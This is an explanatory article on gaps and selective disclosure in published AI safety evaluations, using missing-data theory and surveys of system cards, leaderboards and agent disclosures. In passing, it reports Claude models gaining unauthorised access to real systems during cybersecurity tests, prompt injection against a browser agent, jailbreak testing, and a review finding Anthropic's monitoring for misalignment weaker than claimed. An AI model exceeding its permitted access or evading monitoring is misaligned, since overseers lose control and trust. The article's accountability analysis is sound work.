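# Selective evaluation and missing results in AI safety reporting

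## What counts as a missing safety result?

Companies that build large AI models test them for safety, as do government institutes, non-profit groups and academics. Some tests measure whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a pathogen. Others check for harmful behaviour, such as lying to a user, or for ways around the safeguards against misuse. The outcome of any of these tests is a safety result. Regulators, customers and journalists who want to know which model is safer mostly rely on published results, because running the tests themselves is expensive and sometimes impossible. Many results never reach them because nobody ran the test, the company kept the result private, or evaluators could not get access to the model.

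It is easiest to picture the public record as a grid, with a row for each model and a column for each safety test. Here is a small invented one:

| | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Prompt injection | Help with biology | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | result | result | – | result | – |
| Model B | result | – | result | – | – |

The table shows results for both models on only one of its five tests. On the other four, the claim that model A is safer than model B depends on what the blanks would have contained. Neither model has a public result on sabotage.

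Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, built a grid of this kind from public sources, covering 84 models and 133 benchmarks (standardised tests, in this case mostly of capability, with safety as one category among many). Even after they removed the models and benchmarks with the fewest scores, under a quarter of the cells were filled. Most of the gaps were for less popular models and benchmarks, and there were almost no scores where the two overlapped. A wider grid would be emptier still. A result is therefore missing only relative to someone's list of tests that should be included, and a test nobody has thought of doesn't show up as a blank.

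### Who fills the cells

A developer usually releases each major model with a document that reports the model's tests and safeguards. This document is usually called a system card, though some developers call it a model card or a model report. Testing by the model's developer is first-party evaluation, and testing by anyone else is third-party evaluation.

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, compared developers' own reporting with outside evaluations on subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental impact, using 186 first-party reports from model releases and 248 sources that appeared afterwards. Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial. Outsiders covered bias and harmful content more broadly and rigorously, but only the developer can report with authority where its training data came from or what the model cost to build. The study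 excluded reports that the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and the research groups METR and Apollo Research write in cooperation with developers, because those reports deal with matters like biosecurity. These organizations are among the most important third-party evaluators of dangerous capabilities, and they too depend on developers, because versions of a model without safeguards are not generally available.

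The labels apply to individual cells rather than whole documents. Twenty of the sources in that survey came from developers who reported results for rivals' models next to their own, so a single table could contain both first-party and third-party results. Other comparison tables involve less testing than they seem to. Anthropic explains in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that its figures for other developers' models generally come from those developers' publications or from public leaderboards, though it ran some of the tests itself. If a developer has published no result for a test, other developers' tables are likely to leave that cell blank too.

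### How a cell comes to be empty

In the simplest case, nobody ran the test. For Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-range model, Anthropic limited its chemical and biological testing to automated assessments. It ran no red-teaming sessions, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model, and no uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model than without it. Anthropic wrote in the model's *System Card* (2026) that it left these out because Sonnet 5 does not push the capability frontier and these methods need a lot of human labour.

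Sometimes a developer runs a test and does not publish the result. Outsiders rarely learn of this, so the clear examples are the ones developers admit to. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra through a suite of more than 13,000 tasks, built from five benchmarks, to see how well the model could control the wording of its written reasoning. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI published only the results from the three question-and-answer benchmarks and said these closely tracked the full suite. That may well be a fair summary, but the public cannot check the unpublished results.

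Partial publication is harder to notice because the table cell looks full. A safety score applies to a particular version of a model in a particular set-up, and a different set-up can give quite a different score. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) gives an example from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Splitting a task into pieces, having the model handle each piece separately and merging the answers lowered the safety rate by 1 to 38 percentage points, depending on the model. The paper proposes that system cards include a grid for each model, with safety tests as rows and deployment set-ups as columns.

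OpenAI published results for two settings of one group of tests, in which an AI agent works through office tasks with many chances to leak data or spend money without permission. Without instructions about when to ask the user for approval, the older GPT-5.6 Sol produced unwanted outcomes in 18.8% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 3.4%. With the instructions, the figures were 8.0% and 3.0%. A reader who saw only one setting would see a gap of either about 15 percentage points or 5, and would not know that the other result existed.

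The number of attempts is another such setting. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, looked for public evidence on how well ten models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to bypass a model's refusals. They found directly reported single-attempt figures for seven of the models and hundred-attempt figures for two. A single-attempt figure does not measure how well a model resists someone who keeps trying.

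Reports also differ in whether the safeguards were on during testing. OpenAI runs many of its tests without the classifiers and other protections used in its products, to see the model's underlying behaviour. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have the same model weights but stricter and looser safeguards respectively, and Anthropic tested whichever suited the question, noting each time which it was. Not every report is so clear. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 0 to 2 on how fully they described different aspects of the testing. Procedures averaged 1.15, while access and resources, a heading that includes whether the testers had the model with or without safeguards, averaged 0.35. Readers of many of these reports therefore cannot be sure whether a result is for the model with or without its safeguards.

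It can even be unclear which row a result belongs in. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that evaluators ran Claude Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, and found that it refused about 35% of the tasks and switched to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, partway through. The evaluators therefore made two comparisons, one on the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and one that included the mixed answers.

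Results can also be missing because of problems with access. An outside group might ask a developer for the version of a model without safeguards and receive only the public one, or nothing. Evaluators can also refuse a developer's terms. The ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains a test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's data-retention terms would have exposed its private test questions. This was a capability test, but a safety evaluator with secret questions would face the same choice. The foundation said it would post results if it could test the model without sharing the questions.

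Some results are missing only temporarily. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September 2026. On 22 September, it corrected the model's scores on a set of health tests, which it had run with a faulty configuration, and added results on updated versions of its alignment tests. Anyone who used the card to choose a model before then saw the incorrect health scores and lacked the updated alignment results.

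Finally, a whole row can be absent because the company uses the model only internally. A company may never publish a system card for a model it doesn't release. OpenAI's staff worked with Astra before its release, first under a restricted deployment and then more widely, and the public had no system card for it during that time.

### Three reasons for a blank, after Rubin

Most of these gaps look the same in a published table, which shows a dash or, more often, doesn't mention the test. Readers can infer different things from a gap depending on whether it is related to the score that would have appeared there. The statistician Donald Rubin gave this question its modern form in *Inference and Missing Data* (1976). He treated the pattern of gaps as having its own probability, which an analyst is only sometimes justified in ignoring.

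Let $Y$ be all the scores in the grid, including unpublished ones, along with anything else on record about the models, such as their prices. Let $R$ be a grid of the same shape, with a 1 where a value is public and a 0 where it is not. (The original uses $U$ and $M$ instead of $Y$ and $R$, as *When is Y_obs missing and Y_mis observed?* (2018) points out.) $R$ splits $Y$ into a public part, $Y_{obs}$, and an unpublished part, $Y_{mis}$. The three conditions restrict how the pattern of gaps may depend on these two parts.

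Results are missing completely at random (MCAR) if the pattern depends on neither:

$$P(R \mid Y_{obs}, Y_{mis}) = P(R)$$

If a disk fails and destroys the log file of one test before anyone has read it, the public loses some information. But the failure does not depend on the model's score, so the surviving scores are not systematically better or worse than the lost one.

Results are missing at random (MAR) if the pattern may depend on what people can see but, given that, not on what they cannot:

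$$P(R \mid Y_{obs}, Y_{mis}) = P(R \mid Y_{obs})$$

The name "missing at random" (MAR) is misleading, because nothing has to be random in the everyday sense. Suppose an evaluator skips a test on every model above a certain price. Expensive models may well be more capable, and so more dangerous, than cheap ones, in which case the missing scores differ systematically from the published ones. The results are still MAR if, among models of the same price, the evaluator is no more likely to skip the ones that would have done badly. The results missing because Anthropic decided not to run human trials on Sonnet 5 also seem to be MAR, if the stated reason is the whole reason, because the decision was based on a comparison of capabilities for which the company published scores.

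Results are missing not at random (MNAR) if the probability that they are missing, $P(R \mid Y_{obs}, Y_{mis})$, still depends on the missing values $Y_{mis}$ after accounting for the observed values $Y_{obs}$. For example, if a developer runs a jailbreak test and includes the score in the system card only if it is good, the score's absence is evidence that it was bad.

MAR is useful because it can let an analyst ignore the reasons for the gaps. Rubin showed that this is appropriate for likelihood-based inference, including Bayesian inference, when the data are MAR and the parameters that govern the gaps are "distinct" from those that govern the scores, meaning roughly that knowing one set would give no information about the other. The analyst must still account for the gaps themselves. In the example of the expensive models, a plain average of the published scores would be misleading, so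 the analysis has to include price.

Later writers have not always used these terms in the same way. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, point out that Rubin's 1976 paper does not contain the phrase "missing completely at random", and that his definition of MAR concerns only the pattern of gaps that actually occurred. Many textbooks use a stricter version that covers every pattern that could have occurred, which Mealli and Rubin (2015), in *Clarifying missing at random and related definitions*, call "missing always at random". For example, a developer might have a policy of withholding bad scores but get only good ones this year and publish them all. This year's record meets Rubin's definition because no results are missing, but it fails the stricter one because the policy would have hidden a bad score. Rubin's definition is adequate for judging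 this year's models, but judging the developer's reporting requires the stricter one.

### Why the published scores cannot settle the matter

Suppose 100 models take a pass-or-fail safety test. The public record contains 54 passes, 6 fails and 40 blanks. One explanation is that developers publish 60% of results regardless of the outcome. In that case, 90 models passed and 10 failed, so 4 of the 40 blanks are fails. The unpublished results would then be missing completely at random (MCAR), which is a special case of missing at random (MAR).

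Another explanation is that 30 of the 40 blanks are fails. In that case there were 64 passes and 36 fails, and developers published 84% of the passes but only 17% of the fails. This would be a strong case of MNAR, yet it produces the same record of 54 passes, 6 fails and 40 blanks. So does any other number of hidden fails from 0 to 40. More arithmetic on the 60 published results can't show which explanation is right, because all of them fit those results.

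The general argument has the same shape. The probability of the full grid and its gaps splits into two factors:

$$P(Y_{obs}, Y_{mis}, R) = P(Y_{obs}, R) \times P(Y_{mis} \mid Y_{obs}, R)$$

The public record consists of the visible scores and the pattern of blanks, so it provides evidence about the first factor. The second factor describes the unseen scores, given everything visible. By Bayes' rule, MAR is equivalent to the claim that removing $R$ from the second factor would leave it unchanged. This means that, given the visible scores, knowing that a score is unpublished gives no further information about its value. Because the claim concerns only unseen scores, an analyst can judge whether it is plausible but cannot test it against the published scores without another assumption.

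MCAR is easier to rule out. If expensive models have clearly more blanks than cheap ones, whether a result is missing depends on price, and MCAR is false. Telling MAR from MNAR requires information from outside the grid, such as results from running the missing tests or a list of the tests the developer ran.

### Blanks without blame

A missing score is not necessarily a bad one. OpenAI dropped two of its older tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the model will read, because recent models scored too close to the top to be told apart. GPT-6 Astra's missing scores on those two tests would most likely have been good. In the ARC Prize case, two organisations had policies that were each understandable but incompatible. Ulurmak and Kurban, who marked each cell of their ten-model grid by whether the evidence behind it was direct or estimated, attribute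 the differences they found to the available documentation and say explicitly that they are not describing developers' intent.

Omitting a result because of its value can be harmless. Anthropic ran its automated chemical and biological tests on several snapshots of Sonnet 5 (copies saved at different points in training) and reported only the highest score for each test. The other scores are MNAR by definition, because they were omitted for being lower. But a higher score on these tests means a more dangerous model, and Anthropic stated its reporting rule, so readers know every omitted score was at least as reassuring as the reported one.

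## How much of the public safety record is missing?

The share of the record that is missing depends on which models and tests are counted, so nobody can give a single percentage. Several groups have chosen their own lists and counted the blanks. On most of these lists, more than half of the safety entries are empty.

### Seven social impacts, scored from 0 to 3

Reuel and colleagues did the most detailed count, using the 186 release reports and 248 other sources described in the previous section. They gathered these between July and October 2025 and scored each on seven topics: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups of people, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of data labelers and content moderators. A report scored 0 on a topic if it had nothing specific about it, 1 for a vague mention ("we check for X"), 2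 for a concrete result with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result. The scores measure how much a report discloses, so a report on a badly designed test could still score 3.

First-party reports averaged 0.77 and third-party reports 2.64, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to developers. A developer got a zero for every topic it left out, while third parties seem to have been scored only on the topics they chose to study, so a paper on bias would not lose points for leaving out energy use. The third-party papers also had to be peer-reviewed, and reviewers tend to insist on a description of the method.

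The published averages allow a rough correction. Release reports alone averaged about 0.56 (the 0.77 seems to include fuller reports that some developers published later). Excluding the zeros, which are topics on which developers published nothing, raises that average to about 1.7. So a little over half of the gap between 0.56 and 2.64 comes from those missing topics, and the rest comes from thin reporting on the topics developers did cover.

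| Topic | Release reports with nothing on it | Third-party results found |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Sensitive content | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance | 65% | 386 |
| Environmental cost | 59% | 154 |
| Privacy | 83% | 162 |
| Financial cost | 54% | 164 |
| Data and moderation labour | 92% | 0 |

Of the 1,302 combinations of report and topic, 873 (67%) were blank. Outsiders filled some of these gaps, especially on sensitive content. They had nothing on labour, where the evidence is in the developers' own records.

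Reporting has also become less detailed in some areas. The four models released in the third quarter of 2022 averaged 2.25 for reporting on environmental cost, while the eleven released in the third quarter of 2025 averaged 0.18. A different mix of developers could explain part of this drop, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within individual companies. Meta reported in detail on bias for its OPT model and the first two generations of Llama, but mentioned it only vaguely for its most recent release in the sample. The trend on bias is less steady, with the average rising from 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.09 in the third. Each quarter includes so few models that a handful of releases can change the average substantially.

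Some missing results are published later. OpenAI published its fairness results for GPT-3.5 about a year and a half after it released the model, when many people had already decided whether to use it.

### What ten interviewees said

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people in September and October 2025 to find out why developers leave these topics out. Five worked at companies, two at non-profits, two at universities and one at a civil-society organisation.

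One company employee said that bias got reasonable attention but was not a priority, and that in the current political climate "it's something we downplay". The employee added that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". An employee of another company called the environment a touchy subject, and said companies report nothing because they don't want to look bad. Sensitive content gets more attention for much the same reason, since a model that produces hate speech embarrasses its developer. Interviewees said companies already treat that as a business risk.

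Interviewees also gave more mundane explanations. They complained that good methods don't exist for most of the seven topics and take a great deal of time to invent. One at a non-profit lacked the research staff. Another pointed out that the impact of a given amount of energy depends on where the data centre is, and that some computing providers won't disclose even its zip code.

Ten interviewees are too few to show how common each motive is. The researchers recruited them through professional contacts, and interviewers were told to show them the charts of reporting trends before asking for an explanation, which may have steered the answers. But several developers used to publish figures on their environmental impact and then stopped, which is evidence from outside the interviews that difficulty isn't the only reason these figures are missing.

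### Chemical and biological tests

The survey left out biosecurity and similar dangers, which are central to many decisions about whether a model is safe to release. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examines this area in three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It checks each chemical or biological benchmark in them against STREAM, a checklist of what a reader needs to know about such a test. Two analysts judged most of the tests independently, all three authors settled the disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object.

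Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met at least partly by one or more developers, and the other seven by none. No developer gave an example question, fully described how it got the best performance out of the model, or said what results would have changed its conclusion. Individual tests met fewer criteria than the combined total of 16. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 for one on long-form biological risk questions. For their best-documented tests, Anthropic met 11 of 23 and Google met 5 of 19.

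These details can change what a score means. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory work. It used a version with one correct choice per question. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must select every correct choice. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that the new model was no better at troubleshooting laboratory work than the old one.

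Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison is loose because the experts took the harder version of the test. Google had published all six scores, but the public could not tell from its report that the model was performing at about expert level.

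Reed and colleagues chose reports for their detail. Some other companies had published no report for their flagship models, or too little to compare. STREAM did not exist when the three developers wrote their reports, so the results are better read as a description of reporting habits in spring 2025 than as a failure to follow a standard.

### Benchmarks that several developers share

A result is most useful for comparing models when several developers publish results for the same test. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows which results developers had reported for seven prominent models on nine benchmarks of general capability and nine of safety and responsible AI. The safety benchmarks include BBQ for bias, HarmBench for harmful requests and WMDP for knowledge useful in making weapons. Developers had reported 36 of the 63 possible capability results and 5 of the 63 possible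 safety results. Three of those five were for Claude Opus 4.5, one was for GPT-5.2 and one was for Mistral 3 Large. Gemini 3, DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4.1 had no reported safety results.

The table's 58 missing results are good evidence that readers cannot compare these models on shared safety tests, but much weaker evidence about whether developers ran those tests or how carefully they tested their models. Stanford HAI notes that the companies do test their models internally but rarely publish results on a common set of benchmarks. A developer could fill a long system card with its own tests and still have an empty column in the table. The nine safety benchmarks are also fairly old (BBQ dates from 2021 and several others from 2024), and a developer may have moved on to harder ones.

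Stanford HAI also gives average scores from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on indicators ranging from training data to effects after release. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Stanford HAI names training data, computing resources and impact after deployment as the major gaps. The index covers risk evaluations only in broad terms, so the 18-point drop does not mean that developers published fewer safety results.

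### Missing settings and missing second opinions

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger, mostly automated count, by a team that overlaps with the one behind the social-impact survey. It combines public leaderboards, evaluation logs and community contributions into one database, which held 101,955 results on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks on 4 June 2026. These results covered 49,865 of about 3.7 million possible model-benchmark pairs, or roughly 1.4%, compared with 23.3% in the trimmed grid of Zeng and Papailiopoulos. The two figures are compatible, because most of the 5,816 models are of little interest to most evaluators.

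Of the results that were reported, 96.5% lacked at least one of the minimum settings that someone would need to repeat the test. The limit on the length of the model's answer was missing for 95.6%, and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, was missing for 93.9%. Repeating a test of an agent (a system that carries out tasks with tools) also requires the evaluation plan and the limits on the agent, and no result included either. For 180 pairs with results from both the developer and an outsider, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers supplied none.

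In addition, 98.2% of the pairs had results from only one party. The developer was the only source for 15.1% of pairs on agent benchmarks and 12.5% on general ones, but for just 0.8% on safety benchmarks. The 0.8% applies to safety benchmarks that outsiders can run, because the database draws heavily on public leaderboards and standard testing software. The database is unlikely to include a test that a developer designed itself and described only in a system card. The figure is therefore probably a poor guide to how often readers must rely on developers' word about the tests of dangerous capabilities on which developers base their release decisions.

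When several organisations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Three organisations' scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a mathematics test, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. Some of these differences may be errors in matching, because the software that matched benchmark names was right only 77.4% of the time in a check and could have treated two different tests as one. The missing settings make it hard to tell how much of the disagreement is real.

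### Agents and internal models

Most of these counts cover models, but people increasingly use agents built on them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 30 prominent agents up to 31 December 2025. It found no internal safety results for 25 of them and no information on third-party testing for 23. The index has eight safety fields for each agent, and 135 of the resulting 240 entries were empty. Nine agents had capability benchmark results. Only four had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

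Staufer and colleagues counted only information about the agent itself, not about the underlying model. This makes the figures look worse for a company that builds on GPT or Claude, whose developers publish long system cards. But the rule has a good reason, because an agent's tools, memory and permissions affect what it does, and a test of the bare model doesn't cover them. Security researchers found in 2025 that Perplexity's Comet, an agent that operates a web browser with little supervision, was vulnerable to prompt injection. Staufer and colleagues found no published safety evaluation of Comet as an agent. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, 13 of the 30 agents have "frontier levels" of autonomy, and only four of those come with any safety evaluation of the agent itself.

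The index left out products that companies use only internally, and the other counts also rely on public releases or public results. So none of them includes missing results for models the public doesn't know about. If a company's most capable model is unreleased, some of its most important safety results may not even be counted as missing.

### Where the gaps cluster

Some developers leave more gaps than others, but their ranking depends on which kinds of information are checked. In the social-impact survey, Google's release reports averaged 1.30 and Meta's 1.18, ahead of OpenAI at 0.74, Anthropic at 0.51 and Mistral at 0.32. xAI's three releases scored zero in every category. Meta owes much of its position to its scores on environmental cost, which averaged 2.75, compared with zero for Anthropic. In the Agent Index, however, Anthropic's Claude Code was the only product with information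 in all eight safety fields, while Manus and Moonshot AI's agent each had information in one.

The safety fields were empty 66% of the time for agents that automate business processes, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents. Many companies that sell business agents publish data security certificates and leave customers to set up safeguards.

In the social-impact survey, release reports from American developers averaged 0.72 and those from Chinese developers averaged 0.31. Canada averaged 1.0, but all of its reports came from one company, Cohere. Only one of the five agents from companies incorporated in China had a published safety framework. Staufer and colleagues had native speakers check for documents in Mandarin, but still warn that the companies may follow standards without documenting it publicly. Outside evaluators make the record more uneven because they prefer popular models.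 They test American models most and Chinese models second most, so a little-known model from elsewhere may have a thin report from its developer and no outside evaluation.

Developers who let people download their models' weights disclosed more about financial cost, and probably about environmental impact, than developers who didn't. On the other five topics, there was no clear difference between open and closed models.

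Patterns this strong rule out results missing completely at random (MCAR), but the results could still be missing at random (MAR) or missing not at random (MNAR). Business agents might have more blanks because their makers rarely run safety tests, or because their makers run the tests and withhold results they dislike.

### Withheld or never run

None of these counts can show whether a missing result was withheld or the test was never run. Suppose ten tests are expected and two developers each publish six good results. One developer ran only those six tests, while the other ran all ten and withheld four bad results. Both have 60% coverage, and any index based on public documents will give them the same score.

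Developers could remove the ambiguity by listing the tests they did not run, but they rarely do. Under Reuel and colleagues' scoring guide, a report that stated it had no evaluation on a topic would still get a zero, but they never had to use this rule. Staufer and colleagues recorded "None" where they could confirm that something did not exist and "None found" where they had only failed to find it. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries and received substantive comments on only 4 of the 30 agents. For most of the others, "None found" could mean that the company has no safety results, or that it has some and did not reply.

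## Why do developers leave out tests or hold back results?

Published documents seldom show whether a developer skipped a test or kept the result private, but sometimes there is other evidence. A company may explain the omission to a journalist or publish a missing report a few weeks late. Occasionally an outsider gets to read what the company withheld.

### Reports that arrive after the model

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a system card. On 2 April, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later there was still no card, and *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described the omission as an apparent breach of Google's promises. At the White House in 2023, Google had agreed to publish a report, including safety evaluations,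 for every major public model more powerful than the existing state of the art. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, it promised to be open about its safety testing except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". In the statement Nolan and Kahn report, Google cited neither exception and gave no reason for the delay. Google also didn't answer when asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model.

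Google supplied the missing information later that spring, in the report that Reed and colleagues checked for its chemical and biological tests. By then the model had been on the market for at least two weeks. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI had similarly launched Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes up what it finds, weeks before publishing its system card.

Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that the pressure on companies to be first and fastest had grown. That is plausible, but haste could explain a late card in two ways. The people writing the card may simply have been behind, in which case the delay had nothing to do with the scores and the results were missing at random (MAR) until they appeared. Or a worrying score may have led to more testing or to arguments about the wording. The delay would then have depended on the score, making the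 results missing not at random (MNAR). Two late cards are too few to tell which explanation is right. With a longer list, researchers could check whether late cards contain worse results than punctual ones.

A company can also leave out results by accident when it reports quickly. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. To disclose the incidents quickly, Anthropic used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts, but the search left out some transcripts that it should have covered. Staff found these in August, partly because they were collecting material to give to METR, an outside group, and the transcripts contained a fourth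 incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The public count was wrong for about six weeks. By Anthropic's account, the omission was unintentional because nobody had noticed the fourth incident.

### With safeguards or without, but seldom both

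Some reports are published on time but contain only half of the relevant evidence. Developers can test a model without its safeguards, to see what it could do for someone who got around them, or with its safeguards, to see how well they work. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research group FAR AI, found that most developers reported results from only one of these tests.

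OpenAI reported results for its o1 model both with and without safeguards. Anthropic reported what "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 could do, without clearly defining the term, and gave no results with the normal safeguards. Google reported results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards. Meta wrote that it had not detected a meaningful increase in what malicious users could do with Llama 3.1, but gave few details, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for R1. Some of this was out of date by the time Bowen and colleagues' article appeared in July 2025. The article says that OpenAI had promised safety results for Deep Research, but OpenAI had already published them months earlier.

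To show why both halves matter, Bowen and colleagues ran their own tests on four models. They first asked questions about potentially dangerous chemistry that were too mild to trigger the safeguards. GPT-4o and o1 got 70–75% right, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. Then they rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. GPT-4o complied with half of them and the other three models with fewer than 15%. GPT-4o and o1 look equally worrying on the first test alone, and o1 looks much like Gemini 1.5 Pro on the second alone, although o1 knows far more chemistry and so would be more dangerous if its safeguards failed. The researchers used the first test as a stand-in for testing versions without safeguards, which they had no access to. The developers have those versions and could run the comparison properly.

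Google may have published the half of its results that looked better, since those results covered the model with its safeguards on. That explanation fits Anthropic less well, because results from a model that rarely refuses are usually more alarming. Anthropic's reports at the time focused on whether a model had crossed set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and it may have published only the tests that answered that question. If so, the missing results with safeguards were MAR. Anthropic has since become clearer about which safeguards were on in each test.

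### Twenty-seven private variants

The clearest study of selective disclosure concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where users type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into a score for each model using the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses, allowing for the strength of its opponents. The score measures which answers people prefer, so a model could top the ranking while being quite unsafe. But companies advertise their places in the ranking, so they have a reason to care which scores the public sees.

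*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that the site let a few favoured developers enter several variants of a model under false names, see the scores and make only one public. Between January and March 2025, it counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google. Meta entered its variants shortly before releasing Llama 4, and had another 16 on the site's ranking for models that handle images. The start-up Reka had one private variant, and academic laboratories had none.

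A developer that picks the best of many scores benefits partly from luck, since every score depends on which users voted and what they asked. To measure this, Singh and colleagues entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were around 20 points each way, so a 17-point gap is unremarkable. This is troubling because a developer could climb four places by entering an unchanged model twice and publishing the higher score.

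Real variants differ from one another, so a developer has more to choose from. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well in internal tests. They scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality, and choosing the better version is legitimate. But the margins of error overlap, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much of the gap was quality and how much was luck.

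Each experiment used just one pair of models, because the researchers didn't want to take up too much of the volunteers' time. They used simulations to estimate the effect of testing more variants, but they report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. The direction of the effect is much better established than its size. They also couldn't see the scores of Meta's private variants, so they couldn't calculate how much Meta gained.

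Private variants also give developers more data, because a developer that serves its own model to the site can collect the prompts that users send to it. Singh and colleagues received 5.9% of prompts with one variant in play and 19.4% with three. In a separate experiment, they raised the share of data from the site in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, which increased its win rate on a related benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%. So private testing can raise a later model's score even if the developer never picks a lucky result.

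The researchers had a stake in the results because many of them worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta and Google and had its own models on the site. They disclosed this connection, and their experiment with identical models is simple enough for others to repeat. Singh and colleagues began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer contests than its rivals, and they learned about the private testing when they asked the organisers in November 2024. The next month, the organisers published a policy committing them to show models at consistent rates, but the researchers continued to see differences.

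The site's operators disputed the paper when it came out and said they publish a score only for the model that a developer releases. That doesn't fully answer the criticism, because a developer can still look at the private scores before deciding what to release. Singh and colleagues accept that private testing has legitimate uses, such as trying out a model before its launch. They recommend that the site publish every score, with no option to retract it, and limit each developer to about three variants at a time.

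The unpublished Chatbot Arena scores are missing not at random (MNAR), because developers could leave them out for being lower. The published score was the most flattering one, and readers did not know that developers had a choice. The unpublished scores from Anthropic's biology tests on snapshots of Sonnet 5 were also MNAR, but Anthropic told readers its rule for choosing which score to publish, and it published the most worrying one.

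### Someone who read both versions

Outsiders hardly ever see a withheld safety result next to the published ones. One exception involves Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with some passages removed. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using the company's internal version of the report.

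Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic damage. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

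The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's own report, so Jurkovic and colleagues could compare the two versions but could not check either against the underlying records. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions before publication. The public now knows that the withheld examples were unfavourable but still can't read them.

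This doesn't prove that Anthropic withheld the examples because they were embarrassing. In an earlier risk report, on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it redacted text that could help people misuse its models, or that was commercially sensitive and of too little benefit to the public. An example of failed monitoring could easily be both embarrassing and useful to an attacker. Whatever the reason, the examples are probably missing not at random (MNAR), because Anthropic chose what to remove based on its content.

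The redactions were more extensive in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said the information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check.

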